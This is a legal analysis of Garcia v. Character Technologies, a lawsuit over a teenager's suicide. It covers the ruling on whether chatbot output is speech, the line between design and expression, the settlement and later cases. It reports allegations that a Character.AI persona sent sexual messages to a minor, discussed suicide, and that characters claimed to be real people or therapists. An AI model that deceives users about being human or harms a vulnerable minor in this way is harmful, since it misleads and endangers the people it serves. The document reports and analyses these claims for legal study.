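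Conway did not say whether the Daenerys character was a default or a custom one. In his post on the ruling, Goldman mentions Setzer's "customized Game of Thrones-themed implementation" of the app, which could mean that Setzer set up the character himself. Nothing in Conway's order supports that reading, so Goldman's phrase is not evidence of who created the character. Conway also did not rule on Section 230, which the company had left out of its motion.

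### Whether the chatbot's words are speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the chats were speech that the app's users had a right to receive. Garcia's lawyers replied that the company could not rely on its users' rights.

Conway agreed with the company on that point. She compared the company to the beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), whom the Supreme Court allowed to challenge a law that stopped men under 21, but not women of the same age, from buying certain beer. A business can sometimes defend its customers' rights when a restriction on the business would also restrict its customers.

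The company still had to persuade Conway that the model's output was speech. Its lawyers compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, and courts have protected expression in both media. She said the lawyers had not explained how the model's output was similar to either. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because games communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and Conway wanted a comparable explanation for text from a language model.

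Conway drew on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett thought that an algorithm expresses a person's choice if it removes posts the person has decided to exclude. She was less sure about a company that has an AI tool determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of that AI tool, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it was speech.

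Conway had left the question open, but Garcia's lawyers write on Tech Justice Law's page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, that she "correctly concluded" that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. She actually agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia's lawyers had proposed comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, rather than cases about words.

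A user-made persona might have helped the company here. Barrett was asking whether a person had made an expressive choice, and writing a character's definition involves several. But this argument would support protecting the definition more than protecting each reply, which the creator neither wrote nor saw.

The company doesn't seem to have made this argument. In *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (The New York Times Magazine), Barron (2025) explains that the company's lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, did not need to identify a speaker. Blavin pointed out that dead authors have no constitutional rights, but their words are still speech that living people may read. He did suggest some possible speakers behind Daenerys. Barron lists the company's owners and the people who wrote the model's code, but does not mention the user who made the character.

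### The line between design and expression

In Florida, strict liability for a defect applies only to a "product", and courts generally do not count words or ideas as products. Conway relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the claim was about the app itself, not any idea in it.

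Conway took the same approach, holding that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's objections to the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide concerned content. Conway classed four of her other complaints as being about design: the app didn't confirm users' ages, it lacked ways to report problems, its characters had human mannerisms, and users couldn't screen out indecent material.

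On this approach, a persona's name, description and sample dialogue are ideas and expression, so Garcia could not have won a strict liability claim by arguing that a possessive queen was a dangerous idea for a character. The same would be true of a persona written by an employee, because Conway's distinction depends on what kind of thing caused the harm, regardless of who supplied it.

The company is responsible for the missing age checks, no matter who wrote the persona, because a character's creator cannot add them. A creator could write a character that asks users their age, but could not make the app verify the answer, close a child's account, or offer a reporting tool.

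Human mannerisms are a little harder to classify because some could come from a character's creator. The three dots that appear while a character is "typing" are part of the interface, and no creator can remove them. But a creator could encourage a character to write "Uhm" by supplying sample dialogue full of hesitations. Conway treated these mannerisms as design because Garcia alleged that the company had programmed them into its characters generally. At trial, the company could have used the Daenerys character's definition to argue that some of her mannerisms came from her creator. That would not have explained why, as Garcia alleged, many characters insist that they are real people, since it is unlikely that so many creators separately asked for that.

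Conway also reasoned that even if the conversations themselves harmed Setzer, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is plausible for age checks, since a working check could have kept a 14-year-old out of every conversation. It is less convincing for the typing dots, because the model could have sent the same messages without them.

### The other claims

For the negligence claims, Garcia had to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. Her lawyers argued that the company had a special relationship with him because it controlled the chatbot, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for this. Conway relied instead on the broader Florida rule that people whose activities create a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged such a duty, because the defendants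 had released the app to the public and could control the danger.

A user who fills in the form for one character has not released an app to the public. That user also has little control over the risk, because creators cannot read their characters' chats with other people. So the company could not easily have shifted this duty to the creator of the Daenerys character.

On the deceptive practices claim, Conway counted labels such as "Therapist" among the alleged deceptions without discussing whether users had written them. But she noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Setzer believed the therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because Garcia did allege that he thought the characters were real, a belief Conway attributed to the company's "anthropomorphic design decisions". Goldman objects that a character's claim to be human is part of the fiction, not marketing.

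Conway dismissed only one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and her reasons did not depend on who had written the persona. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and Setzer interacted with the characters only on his devices. Any outrageous conduct was also directed at him rather than at his mother, who was not present for it.

One claim was that the company broke a law against sexual communication with minors. Conway let it continue because neither side had properly argued whether written role-play counts as simulated sexual activity under the statute.

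### Objections to the ruling

Goldman mainly objects that "words strung together" are speech by definition. He thinks Conway could reasonably have asked who was speaking, and he partly blames the defendants for the confusion. In his view, they gave up some of their best First Amendment arguments by relying on listeners' rights. He is also uneasy about defending a listener's right to receive messages when the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to them.

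Other critics focus on Conway's use of Barrett's opinion. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that Barrett was discussing software that sorts or removes other people's posts, while Character.AI produces new text. FIRE (2025), in its brief supporting an early appeal, says that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the legal implications "might" be different. It also notes that people have already sued AI companies for defamation, which would make no sense if chatbot output were not speech.

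These objections are persuasive. The Daenerys character's messages communicated ideas to their reader, and Barrett's tentative questions are a weak basis for doubting that. Still, Conway had only declined to decide the matter early, and she could have changed her mind after hearing more evidence.

FIRE goes further than the other critics on authorship, arguing that a chatbot's output contains the expression of both the developer, who trains the model, and the user, who guides it. By "user" it mostly means the person chatting, and it does not discuss a third person who might have written the persona.

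FIRE's brief also uses Garcia's own allegations against her, quoting one passage in which her lawyers refer to the defendants' "words" and another in which they say the defendants control all the characters. This is awkward for Garcia because greater company control over each character weakens any Section 230 defense but makes it easier to describe the replies as the company's own speech. If a user wrote a detailed persona, the company has a slightly weaker claim to be the speaker, though the chats contain more human expression overall.

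Shannon Vallor, an AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, told Barron that there is "no expressive act" behind a Character.AI persona, only mathematical probabilities turned into text. That is hard to accept for a persona that someone deliberately wrote, though it better describes an individual reply, which nobody chose. Lawrence Solum, who wrote an early paper on free speech rights for AI, was also unconvinced by the company's case, because chatbots lack consciousness and autonomy. Eugene Volokh sided with the company because he worried that if AI output had no protection, Congress could ban chatbots from criticizing the government.

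Even if the output is speech, Garcia's design claims might survive, so the critics need to defeat those too. FIRE cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected an attempt to separate a video game's addictive features from its content. The judge compared it to claiming that a ban on cliffhangers would not affect free speech because it only moves a chapter heading. The comparison works fairly well for a character's mannerisms, which are part of how the story is told, but badly for age checks, which affect who can use the app and not what the characters say.

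Goldman also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online "until we hear otherwise". About a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The ruling does not settle whether the government can require age checks for chatbots, but it shows that the First Amendment does not forbid all such requirements online.

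### The attempt to appeal early

Defendants usually cannot appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, so the company asked Conway for special permission to appeal. According to Mealey's *Family: AI Output Speech Questions Interesting, But Not Appeal Worthy* (2025), Garcia's family opposed the request, arguing that the speech questions might be important but that answering them would do little to move the case forward.

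FIRE's brief had no influence on the outcome. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that Conway denied four requests to file outside briefs because she considered them unhelpful. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she then refused permission for an immediate appeal, reasoning that the lawsuit would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that that court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to review her ruling.

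The lawsuit continued in Judge Conway's court under the second amended complaint, and she set the trial for November 2026. One of the company's founders was still trying to get out of the case in December 2025, according to the timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court in a filing quoted by Dawn that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" covering all the claims between them. Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, names the settling defendants as Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

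Legal Newsline reports that Conway dismissed Garcia's case the same day. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the parties had 90 days to finalize the deal or, with good cause, reopen the case. The terms were not public. In a later joint statement, the company and Garcia's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center promised to keep working on youth safety and praised the company's recent safety measures. The passages Duffy and Legal Newsline quote do not mention who made the character.

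The date the settlement became final is less clear. An Orlando law firm claimed a share of the money in February 2026, and Law360 still called the settlement "pending" on February 24.

Because the case ended this way, no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Other judges may find her reasoning useful but do not have to follow it. The company never had to show at trial who had created the Daenerys character or what its definition contained.

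### Later cases against the company

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects Character Technologies when a user made the character. The case most likely to raise the issue is the one Kentucky filed on January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement notice. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first lawsuit by a state over harm from a chatbot.

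Kentucky's approach is close to Garcia's. In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) says the company "designed, built, marketed, and distributed" the chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state also objects to characters that called themselves psychologists or doctors, and to others based on children's shows such as "Bluey". Users may well have made many of these characters, and the company would have reason to point that out. The article, published on December 7, mentions no court ruling on the allegations.

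The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, so a ruling in a private lawsuit may now take longer. State enforcement cases like Kentucky's can often continue.

The bankruptcy could also affect whether anyone learns who made the Daenerys character, since the company's records are the most likely place to find out. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, writes that the company planned to auction its platform on December 1, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Oregon's attorney general challenged the plan because it did not require the buyer to protect those chats.
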